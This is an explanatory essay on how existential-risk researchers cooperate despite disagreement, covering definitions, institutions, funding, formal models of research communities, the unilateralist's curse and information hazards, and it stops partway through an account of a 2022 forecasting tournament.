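# How existential-risk researchers work together despite disagreement: norms, funding and careers

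## The researchers and what they disagree about

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, uncontrolled artificial intelligence, asteroid impacts and extreme climate change. The field is small and draws on philosophy, physics, biology, computer science, risk analysis and public policy. Its members share a few research centres, funders and training programmes, but they disagree about much, including how to define existential risk.

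### Two terms and a disputed definition

An existential risk, in a broad sense, is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious harm to a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. Researchers have not agreed on how large the share must be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The influenza of 1918 killed somewhere between 17 million and 100 million people, so it meets only the first threshold. Usage also varies. Baum (2015), writing as head of a think tank with "global catastrophic risk" in its name, explained that it concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what others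 mean by existential risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the narrower term its first formal definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), and called a risk "existential" only if it was both global and terminal. Such a risk, if realised, would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". IEET's 2015 essay *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* quotes a plainer, competing definition from the website of a Cambridge research centre: an existential risk threatens the existence of our entire species.

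The two definitions look similar but classify some futures differently. Suppose people live sustainably and fairly for another billion years but never make another major technological advance. Bostrom's definition counts this as an existential catastrophe because humanity never reaches the technological maturity that he thinks its potential consists in. The Cambridge definition does not, because the species survives. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use this case to suggest that few people would consider such a future as bad as extinction by nuclear war. Or suppose *Homo sapiens* gives way to enhanced descendants who flourish. Bostrom would not consider this a disaster, even though the species has ended. In an FAQ quoted in LessWrong's *Existential risk*, his institute says that "humanity" here does not mean the biological species.

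Later definitions try to stay neutral. The philosopher Toby Ord writes of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential but leaves open what that potential is. He thinks humanity should first reach safety and then work out its aims in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell which events threaten our potential without some idea of what it is. They also ask how much potential must be lost, and how permanently, before a risk counts as existential. They partly grant the reasonable reply that some outcomes, most obviously extinction, would ruin nearly everyone's hopes, whatever those hopes are. They propose studying the causes of extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. This works well for an asteroid but less well for a permanent dystopia, because recognising a dystopia requires values.

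### From the atomic scientists to today's centres

Organised concern about human survival began with the people who built the atomic bomb. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, which introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together from 1957 to discuss world affairs. SJ Beard and Emile Torres tell this history in the first chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). They point out that earlier scientists mostly warned of one danger at a time, and they date the field as a unified subject from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which covered the dangers together and examined what they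 had in common.

Four institutions followed within twelve years. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, but it lasted nineteen. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough recounts its closure in April 2024. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett first discussed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the think tank that Baum heads, at the 2010 meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, according to GCRI's *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*. They launched it the next year. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. They announced it before they had premises or long-term money, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential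 Risk*. The physicist Max Tegmark started the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in 2014.

CSER is now one of the main academic centres. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) covers it along with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, which the physicist Daniel Holz founded. XLab's funders include the Future of Life Institute. Only a handful of centres work on several existential risks; most specialise in one, such as nuclear war or climate change. GCRI also continues, and Baum is still its executive director (Baum, 2026).

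### Effective altruism, longtermism and the techno-utopian approach

Much of the field's money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. The movement's early concern was global poverty. Its members compare causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (roughly, how much progress extra effort would bring), and many still favour fighting malaria or ending factory farming, so a large part of the movement has nothing to do with existential risk. But Beard and Torres, in the Beard and Hobson volume, judge that a large portion of existential-risk scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. This is the impression of two insiders about the years up to 2020, and they give no count.

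Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its force comes from the number of people who could live in the future. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another 10 million years. If all of them count, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 500 million lives in expectation. If only the 8 billion or so people now alive count, the same action saves about 8,000. Either figure could justify some spending on asteroid detection, but only the larger one makes such work a higher priority than nearly everything else a donor might do. A researcher can therefore care about existential risk without being a longtermist. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, holds that extinction would be bad because of the harm to people living through it, and she wants more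 attention to slow problems such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity.

The "techno-utopian approach" is a label that two critics, Cremer and Kemp, apply to a combination of three doctrines: transhumanism, which sees value in humans becoming something more than human; total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of well-being, if necessary by adding happy people; and a strong form of longtermism. They call it the field's original and by far most influential approach, pointing to the citations of Bostrom's papers and to some of the best-known books, such as Ord's *The Precipice*. This shows that the ideas have spread widely, but not how many working researchers accept all three doctrines. Cremer and Kemp also say that individual thinkers vary and that the label describes an ideal type.

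Beard and Torres would add a more recent group, in which they include themselves. This group studies how failures spread through food, energy and political systems, and has no single ethical theory. Both accounts of the field come from participants who take sides. Still, in both accounts, people with quite different reasons for caring about extinction now work in the same few institutions.

### Four kinds of disagreement

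Some of the disagreements are about facts and probabilities, including the one over nuclear winter. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years, causing harvests to fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh compares two teams that model it. Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, while Reisner and colleagues expect the fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder results. The amount of soot and its spread are cruxes, meaning that a modeller who changed their mind about them would have to change the forecast.

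Probabilities are harder to estimate, because there is often nothing to model. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, with most of the risk coming from AI, at one in ten. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high. In a 2008 survey, specialists put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent. This supports Ord's estimate less than it appears to, because both numbers rest on subjective judgement and Ord's also includes permanent collapse and dystopia.

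Researchers also disagree about how to look for danger. In the case of volcanoes, Ord starts from the hazard and asks which eruptions are big enough to threaten humanity, so he concentrates on supervolcanoes. Lara Mani and her co-authors start from what people have built. They mapped active volcanoes against pinch points in global manufacturing and transport, and concluded that a fairly small eruption near one of these points could do harm worldwide. Data on eruption frequencies will not settle this disagreement, because the researchers are answering different questions.

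Such disputes need not stop people from working together. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox wrote a peer-reviewed reply to Baum on risk assessment, which is listed on CSER's *Seth Baum* page. The page also lists a report Baum wrote with nine others, including Catherine Rhodes, who has published with Beard.

Researchers who agree on all the facts can still disagree about values and politics, including how much liberty to give up to reduce a risk and who gets to decide. Bostrom has argued that if technology one day lets small groups cause mass destruction, the world may need surveillance and policing on an extreme scale. Rees shares the fear, and told Physics Today that a lone person in a laboratory could create a pathogen, but he worries about how to remove that risk without intrusive surveillance. Cremer and Kemp add that an authoritarian state might take over any such surveillance system.

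Finally, there are doubts about personal conduct and trust. Beard and Torres raise the possibility that scholars have kept criticisms of effective altruism to themselves for fear of losing funding. This suspicion is hard to investigate because unvoiced criticism leaves no record. It can do damage even if it is false, because people who think their colleagues are holding back have less reason to treat agreement as a sign of being right.

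Arguments in the field often mix questions of fact with questions of value. Ord, who ranks AI as the greatest danger, recommends research on making advanced AI safe. Cremer and Kemp ask why he does not recommend slowing or halting its development. The answer depends partly on whether a halt is feasible and partly on how much one values the technology's possible benefits.

### Norms, funding and careers

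Norms, funding and careers shape how people who disagree in these ways cooperate. Norms are shared expectations about how to argue, whom to consult, and what to publish or withhold. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a hard case for these norms. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every infected animal, and the work soon appeared in the open literature.

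Which lines of work continue depends on funding. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that first developed effective altruism's framework for comparing causes, had given the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) more than $20 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum (2024), the movement's discussion site. A centre with one very large donor depends on that donor more than a centre with ten small donors depends on any one of them, even if the large donor never interferes.

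Training programmes bring people into the field, and the people who design them or choose their students influence which methods and values the next cohort will find normal. CSER's master's degree in global risk and resilience began in 2025 with about 30 students from 14 countries, and a doctoral programme should follow in 2027. XLab has run a summer fellowship since 2022, with more than 100 participants so far.

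### Why the effects are hard to measure

It would be useful to know whether any of this makes catastrophe less likely, or at least improves the research. The first obstacle to finding out is that people choose to enter the field. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judges acts by their results. Effective altruists are usually sympathetic to utilitarianism, the best-known of these theories. If researchers in the field turned out to share that sympathy, a survey taken at one time could not show whether training and grants had persuaded them or the field had attracted people who already thought that way at school.

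There is also no second existential-risk community, with different funders and customs, to compare with the real one. Climate science and disaster studies are possible stand-ins, but they differ from existential-risk research in age, size, data and much else, so a difference in results would have many possible explanations.

The hardest problem is that success would mean no catastrophe happens. Bostrom wrote of existential risks that "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", and there is not much opportunity to learn from successes either. If Ord's estimate of one in six per century is spread evenly over the years, the chance of getting through the 24 years since Bostrom's paper without a catastrophe is about 96 per cent. If the field's work had halved the risk for the whole period, the chance would be about 98 per cent. Because these chances are so close, the absence of a catastrophe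 is almost no evidence that the work has helped. It cannot rule out harm either, which matters because Cremer and Kemp think that some of the field's recommendations could increase the danger.

Asteroids are a partial exception. Astronomers have tracked 95 per cent of those more than a kilometre across and estimate the chance of an impact this century at about 1 in 120,000, a figure that ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from Ord. They can see their knowledge improve without waiting for a collision, because they understand the mechanism and can count the objects. Nobody has a comparable catalogue for AI or engineered pathogens. Studies of cooperation in the field therefore measure more immediate things that can be counted, such as whether opponents' forecasts converge after they argue, who writes papers with whom, where grants go and which jobs trainees take. Showing that changes in these measures lower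 the chance of catastrophe takes a further argument, and people in the field disagree about that argument too.

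## What formal models say about disagreement and restraint

Philosophers and economists have built simple mathematical models of research communities. One line of this work supports diversity, because a community may do better if some members keep working on ideas that most of their colleagues think wrong. Another line, by contrast, supports deference, because a person who could do something drastic alone should sometimes hold back when others judge it harmful. Existential-risk researchers have taken up both. The models show what follows from a set of assumptions, but they contain no data about real research groups, so they can't show whether the assumptions fit any actual community.

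### How a group can learn too fast

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, asked whether scientists do better when they hear about more of each other's results. He used a bandit model, in which a gambler faces two slot machines that pay out at different rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it.

In a medical version of the model, doctors treat a disease with an old drug that they all know works half the time. A new drug arrives that works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and nobody knows which. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better. In each round, doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give the new drug to a batch of patients, and those whose belief is below 0.5 give the old one. All the doctors then use their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with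 to revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The simulation ends when all the doctors are using the old drug or all are almost certain that the new one is better.

In the simulations, the new drug is better, but a doctor who prescribes the old drug learns nothing about the new one. Once all the doctors have gone back to the old drug, they get no more evidence about the new one, so the mistake is permanent.

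Zollman varied which researchers see each other's results. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, while in a complete network everyone sees all the results. He simulated groups of three to ten researchers and also tested every possible network of six. Groups with more connections agreed sooner but more often settled on the worse option. In a complete network, an unlucky batch of results reaches everyone and can lead the whole group to abandon the new drug at once. In a ring, only the few who see those results abandon it, and the others keep collecting data that may persuade those few to try it again.

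A calculation much simpler than Zollman's model, with no networks or Bayesian updating, roughly illustrates the result. Suppose a new method succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and researchers drop it if it succeeds in fewer than half of their trials. One group that pools 20 trials will drop it with probability 12.8 per cent. If the researchers instead form two groups that run 10 trials each and do not share results, each group is more likely to be misled by its smaller sample and drops the method with probability 16.6 per cent. The chance that both groups drop it is only 2.8 per cent, so the community is much less likely to lose the method altogether. However, at least one group drops a good method about 30 per cent of the time.

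The split also protects bad methods. If the method succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, the chance that the single group keeps it is 24 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the two separate groups keeps it is 60 per cent. Isolation is therefore useful only if the groups eventually share their results.

Something similar happened in medicine. In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors had two explanations for stomach ulcers, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Because his study was large and careful, nearly everyone believed it, and serious work on bacteria stopped until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall then found that a bacterium is the main cause, and won a Nobel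 Prize for it in 2005. Each doctor who trusted Palmer was behaving sensibly. Still, this is one case, and it is famous because the neglected theory turned out to be right, whereas nobody keeps a list of the theories that scientists were right to drop after one big study.

A 2010 version of the model showed that stubbornness can have the same effect as isolation, because researchers with strong initial beliefs do not give up after one bad batch of results. When researchers are both stubborn and isolated, however, their views stay apart for so long that they fail to agree on anything. Disagreement helps when it lasts for a while and then ends. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O’Connor (2022) also stress that the mechanisms that keep researchers working on rival theories can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

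The benefit of isolation also depends on narrow conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with between 4 and 100 researchers, batches of up to 6,000 trials and a wide range of success rates. In the original runs, the better option succeeded with probability 0.501 and the known one with probability 0.5, so a batch of 1,000 trials of the better option misleadingly comes out below half about 46 per cent of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse networks helped only when the group and the batches were small and the two options were nearly equal, and otherwise just slowed everyone down. They conclude that the case for looking for this effect in real communities is weaker than it had seemed, and that a group with a hard problem can improve its results in other ways, without the drawbacks of cutting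 communication.

Existential-risk research meets some of the conditions under which the effect should appear, with few researchers, little data and rival theories that are hard to tell apart. But the model also assumes that researchers get repeated feedback on whatever they try. People who model nuclear winter can at least check their soot estimates against real fires, but nobody can run repeated trials of an AI catastrophe. Without feedback, two isolated groups may keep disagreeing, because neither will collect the evidence that would persuade the other.

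### Exploring a landscape

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, gave their simulated scientists 10,201 approaches to choose from, compared with only two options in a bandit model. They represented a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is an approach, meaning a particular combination of question, instruments, method of analysis and background theory. Its height is the importance of what a scientist would find by using that approach. Two hills rise from flat ground, where the importance is zero. The scientists start at random places on the flat ground and learn about the rest of the grid by walking over it or by seeing where others have been.

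Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of searching. "Controls" ignore everyone else. They step forward and keep going if the ground rises. If it falls, they step back and set off in a random new direction. "Followers" look at the eight neighbouring squares and move to one that somebody has already visited, if it is higher than their own. "Mavericks" prefer neighbouring squares that nobody has visited, and step back when the ground falls.

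| Type of scientist | How often 10 of them found both peaks | Share of the two hills that 400 of them covered |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% of runs, in a median of 2,553 cycles | 24% after 500 cycles |
| Followers | Never | 17% after 1,000 cycles |
| Mavericks | 99% of runs, in an average of 80 cycles | 90% after 200 cycles |

Followers do badly because they follow each other's paths, or even their own earlier ones, and most of those who start far from a hill never reach one. Research costs nothing in the model, so these figures imply that everyone should be a maverick. Weisberg and Muldoon avoid that conclusion by adding the assumption that maverick work is more expensive, because a follower can borrow techniques and equipment. They infer that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

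They also claim that mavericks make followers more productive. When they added 10 mavericks to 400 followers, coverage of the hills rose from 17 to 28 per cent. The mavericks' own exploration could account for this increase, since 10 mavericks alone cover 12 per cent in the same 500 cycles. The total number of squares visited is better evidence, as it tripled and then quadrupled when they replaced up to a tenth of the followers with mavericks. But this count includes the flat squares, where there is nothing to find.

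Other philosophers have since found serious problems. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argue that deliberately seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy and that the original case for dividing labour rests on errors. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the result that everyone should explore to implausible modelling choices. Her own landscape model shows a benefit from mixing explorers and followers, though with a restriction. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, reproduced the 2009 results in another programming language but found that small changes in the scientists' rules made an important difference. A funder could not use this literature to calculate what share of mavericks to support.

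The model is also difficult to apply to existential risk because everyone in it agrees on the height of each square. Ord and Mani, who study volcanoes in very different ways, disagree partly about which findings would matter. Representing that disagreement would require a different model, in which each scientist sees different hills.

### Hot and cold search

The philosopher Adrian Currie applied both models to existential-risk research in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, which he wrote among colleagues at CSER, the Cambridge centre. He distinguishes "cold" searches from "hot" ones, borrowing the terms from physics, where cold molecules move slowly and hot ones move fast and erratically. In a cold search, researchers work methodically through the solutions close to what they already believe, while in a hot search they jump to distant ones.

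Currie defines creativity by the likelihood of trying distant solutions. He applies the definition separately to individuals and communities because either can be creative without the other. Cautious people may together explore a wide range of solutions if they start from very different assumptions, while adventurous people may explore few if they lose track of what they have already tried. So a field can become more creative by recruiting people with different starting points, even if none of them is especially bold.

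One of Currie's examples comes from palaeontology. For more than a century, researchers sorted dinosaurs into two main branches, the bird-hipped and the lizard-hipped. In 2017 Baron and colleagues reanalysed the fossils and drew the basic division elsewhere, and a critical response failed to re-establish the old tree. Currie's point, which doesn't depend on who is right, is that palaeontologists now take seriously a range of hypotheses that the old division had ruled out.

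Currie thinks that modern science mostly rewards cold search. Scientists depend on their peers for publications, grants and jobs. Funders like projects with goals stated in advance, and the head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of the junior staff. According to a *Nature* editorial he cites, only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, which gives them good reason to avoid risky research.

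Currie argues that existential risks are mostly unprecedented, that they involve tangled systems whose parts nobody can study in isolation, and that researchers do not even have a full list of what to worry about. He concludes that the subject needs hot search, although playing safe works well for many other problems, and that the ordinary incentives suit it badly. He calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives promote the results that people want from it, given what researchers can find out and what stands in their way. Whether scientists have adapted to their incentives is a separate question, and he thinks they will do that without help. He mentions grants for exploratory research and journals that publish any methodologically sound result as possible remedies. He also wants safety nets for the people involved, because experiments with incentives affect their livelihoods.

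His argument is informal, and he calls his list of the causes of conservatism speculative. He does not measure how conservative existential-risk research is. Most of the pressures he describes belong to university departments and peer-reviewed funding, whereas much of this field's money has come from philanthropists, who may reward other things. If Cremer and Kemp are right that a single approach dominates the field, its members may be staying close to ideas that looked outlandish when Bostrom first published them.

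Mike Schneider, another philosopher of science, doubts that the account applies as widely as it seems to. In *Creativity in the Social Epistemology of Science* (2021), he contrasts it with remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who thinks that theoretical physicists have been too quick to leap to new ideas and too careless about what they have learned from established theories. If Rovelli is right, fundamental physics has had too much hot search, even though Currie's reasoning might lead one to expect it to benefit from hot search because it has little data to test its boldest claims. Schneider concludes that nobody yet understands well how creativity and conservatism affect the health of a science. Rovelli's complaint exposes a problem that Currie himself admits, which is that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one.

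### The unilateralist's curse

The case for deference begins with what economists call the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everybody else there thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same reasoning to acts meant for the common good. Suppose several people could each do something that affects everyone, and each will do it if they think the benefits outweigh the harms. If the act is harmful, most of them will probably see that. But the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic, and the larger the group, the more its most optimistic member is likely to overestimate the act's benefits relative to its harms. They call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can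 happen even when no one is selfish or biased. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. A grazier named Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, an act has a true value, and each person estimates that value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the act is harmful and each of N people wrongly judges it good with probability p, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single person acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent.

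Suppose five people each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a harmful act, independently of one another. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, so if any one of them can act alone, the act goes ahead 41 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, it needs three supporters and goes ahead less than 1 per cent of the time.

A group can also require too much support before acting. Suppose that an act is good, and that each of five people wrongly opposes it with probability 10 per cent. If the group requires unanimity, at least one person blocks the act 41 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this "spoiling" as the same curse in reverse, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. The table shows the results for each number of supporters the group might require.

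| Supporters required | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a good act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three makes sense if harmful and good proposals are equally common and the two mistakes are equally bad. If the harmful act could kill millions of people and the good one would save some money, the group might sensibly require four and accept losing about one good act in twelve.

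Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. Someone who can act or block alone, and who cares about the common good, should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's overall bias. The obvious way to comply is to share evidence and discuss it. When that fails or is impossible, people can correct their own estimates by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else turned out to be against it. In one version of the model, a person who alone has the power to act should go ahead whenever their estimate of the act's value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two people have that power, and to 1, a full standard deviation, if four do. This correction requires no communication, but people need to know roughly how many others could act.

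Most people can't do that calculation for a real decision, but they can keep their own opinion and leave the decision to a law, a vote or even an arbitrary member of the group, such as the tallest. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". In their five-person simulations, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result.

However, they leave open who should get to vote. If only those capable of the act may vote, anyone who thought it a bad idea and therefore never acquired the means is excluded. For example, a poll of the laboratories able to make a dangerous virus would leave out the laboratories that had decided not to learn how, as well as everyone the virus might kill.

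### Information hazards and the cost of silence

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information, such as instructions for making a virus more lethal. Publication closely fits the model of the unilateralist's curse because several laboratories may have the same result, any one person can publish it, and publication can't be undone. Bostrom and colleagues open with an invented case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

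The reasoning supports norms under which researchers consult others before releasing something dangerous and don't treat their own confidence as enough. Similar advice appears on the EA Forum, where existential-risk researchers already talk to each other. Its entry on the unilateralist's curse suggests that group members adopt a procedure for deciding together, deliberate with others before acting, or defer to the beliefs or actions of the rest.

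Scientists have adopted such norms on a larger scale. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought might help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could easily be misused. Bostrom and colleagues say only that the screening may have helped, and an agreement among some journals does not bind the others. The microbiologists were debating a whole line of research, so they could discuss it in public without revealing anything dangerous, which later groups may not be able to do.

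A researcher who asks colleagues whether a specific idea is too dangerous to share has to reveal it to them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that researchers in this position instead imagine how a vote would go. They admit that people tend to overestimate how far others agree with them, but think the exercise would still reduce the bias somewhat.

It is also hard to tell what people think from their silence. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He guessed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to the British bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat. If Rotblat had tried to infer other physicists' views from their silence,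 he could not have distinguished those who judged the idea too dangerous from those who had never had it.

The main objection is that conformity suppresses useful dissent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought he should not. If he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and concede that the historical record does not clearly favour their principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, centres its case against them on that concession.

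They have several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did damage. If the public had been included in a vote, most voters might have supported Ellsberg going ahead. Even if defiance has done more good than harm, this may be because people in the past were far too obedient for other reasons, and the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of defiance. The last reply is coherent, but it makes the principle depend on whether a person's own community is currently too obedient or too reckless, which few people are in a position to know.

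The two lines of theory disagree on this point. Bostrom and colleagues think that science may now have little or no bias against acting alone, because it gives prizes for originality and for being first. Currie thinks that scientists conform too much. Both could be right about different behaviour. A biologist may race to publish a dangerous result on a fashionable topic and still avoid unfashionable topics. In that case, norms that slow publication would address the first problem but not the second.

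Secrecy has another drawback that the five-person calculation leaves out. If a group wrongly suppresses something, outsiders have no way of knowing that there is a mistake to correct, whereas they can see the mistake if the group wrongly publishes something. This is one reason some people in the field complain that others call too many things information hazards. People can also extend the norm from technical details to criticism. Somebody who thinks that an article attacking a major funder would damage efforts to prevent extinction could sincerely describe publishing it as a harmful unilateral act. But critics cannot reasonably let the people they criticise decide whether the criticism appears, and nothing in the model justifies giving only those people a vote.

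### Research and irreversible action

Whether diversity and deference conflict depends first on what people defer about. They conflict directly if people defer in their beliefs. A doctor in the bandit model who adopted the average opinion would stop testing the new drug as soon as most of her colleagues had lost confidence in it. *The Mix Matters*, a preprint that uses a bandit model to study disagreement between peers, attributes this tension to how norms about what to believe interact with norms about how to inquire.

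Rejecting the consensus privately while following it in practice seems to avoid this only partly. In Zollman's model, doctors learn about the new drug only by prescribing it. Similarly, a researcher who privately rejects the consensus but works on the projects it favours produces no evidence against it. To benefit from diversity, a community has to let people act on unpopular beliefs when they choose what to study.

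The field can let researchers pursue different ideas and still restrain dangerous acts if it separates research from irreversible action. If someone spends three years on a bad theory of societal collapse, that time is wasted, but others can point out the mistake. Nobody gets that chance once someone releases a pathogen or tries to cool the planet. Researchers could therefore pursue whatever they find promising but would need broad support for anything that might permanently harm others. Bostrom and colleagues agree that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo an act, but add that undoing it takes resources and that the damage may come before anyone notices.

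With this separation, diversity makes deference work better, because a majority vote is good at catching mistakes that people make independently. Suppose that in the earlier example a shared false assumption misleads all five people 5 per cent of the time, while each of them is still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall. Majority rule now lets the harmful act through about 5 per cent of the time, six times as often as before. People who have the same training, read the same papers and depend on the same funder are more likely to share such an assumption. The vote is more reliable if some of them use different methods or start from different values. They can vote without settling their differences first, because they need only an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why.

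The separation is hardest to maintain when the research itself is dangerous. The Australian researchers created their lethal mousepox strain by accident, so nobody would have seen a reason to call a vote before the experiment. Holding back can also be irreversible. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, a country that vetoed the only mission to deflect it could do as much damage as one that launched a reckless mission.

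A funder that lets several people award grants separately will probably support a wider range of research, in line with the case for diversity. But it also lets the most optimistic of them fund a project that all the others think harmful. This hardly matters for a study of crop failures, so the funder loses little by letting each person decide alone. For an experiment that makes a virus more transmissible, the funder has reason to require more than one person's approval.

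## Experiments in structured argument between opponents

Bostrom and colleagues advise that people who could each do something drastic should share their evidence and talk before acting. In theory, this should bring their judgements together, because the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same probabilities and know each other's current ones. Bostrom and colleagues report doubts about how far the theorem applies in practice, especially because real people start from different assumptions. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has run two experiments in which people who disagreed about existential risk argued for weeks or months, and few changed their minds by much.

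### The norms of argument

Many of the field's habits of argument come from effective altruism and from the rationalist community, a loose group around the LessWrong forum whose members try to reason better. One habit is to state probabilities, because "unlikely" can mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, and two people who both call extinction this century unlikely may never notice that they disagree.

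Opponents can also name their cruxes, the claims that would change their conclusions if they turned out to be wrong about them. In "double crux", a procedure the Center for Applied Rationality taught at its workshops, two people look for a crux they share, which one of them believes and the other doesn't. Suppose Ana thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone and Ben thinks it won't. They find that Ben expects developers to notice dangerous behaviour in time to fix it, and Ana doesn't. If each would switch sides on learning that the other was right about this, they can drop the argument about extinction and look into the smaller question.

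The community also asks people to separate their own impression from the view they hold after deferring to others. A biologist might estimate from the evidence that a risk is 10 per cent, learn that colleagues she respects say 1 per cent, and act on 3 per cent. If she reports only 3 per cent, her colleagues may take it as new evidence for their own low figure, although it partly reflects what they told her.

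The institute's two experiments cannot show what these norms added, because all the participants followed some of them. Everyone stated probabilities, and in the second experiment everyone also looked for cruxes. A controlled test would randomly assign some pairs to look for a double crux and let the others argue as they normally do.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The tournament report lists 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute swaps the totals, giving 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, but its own results include forecasts from 88 superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had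 been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

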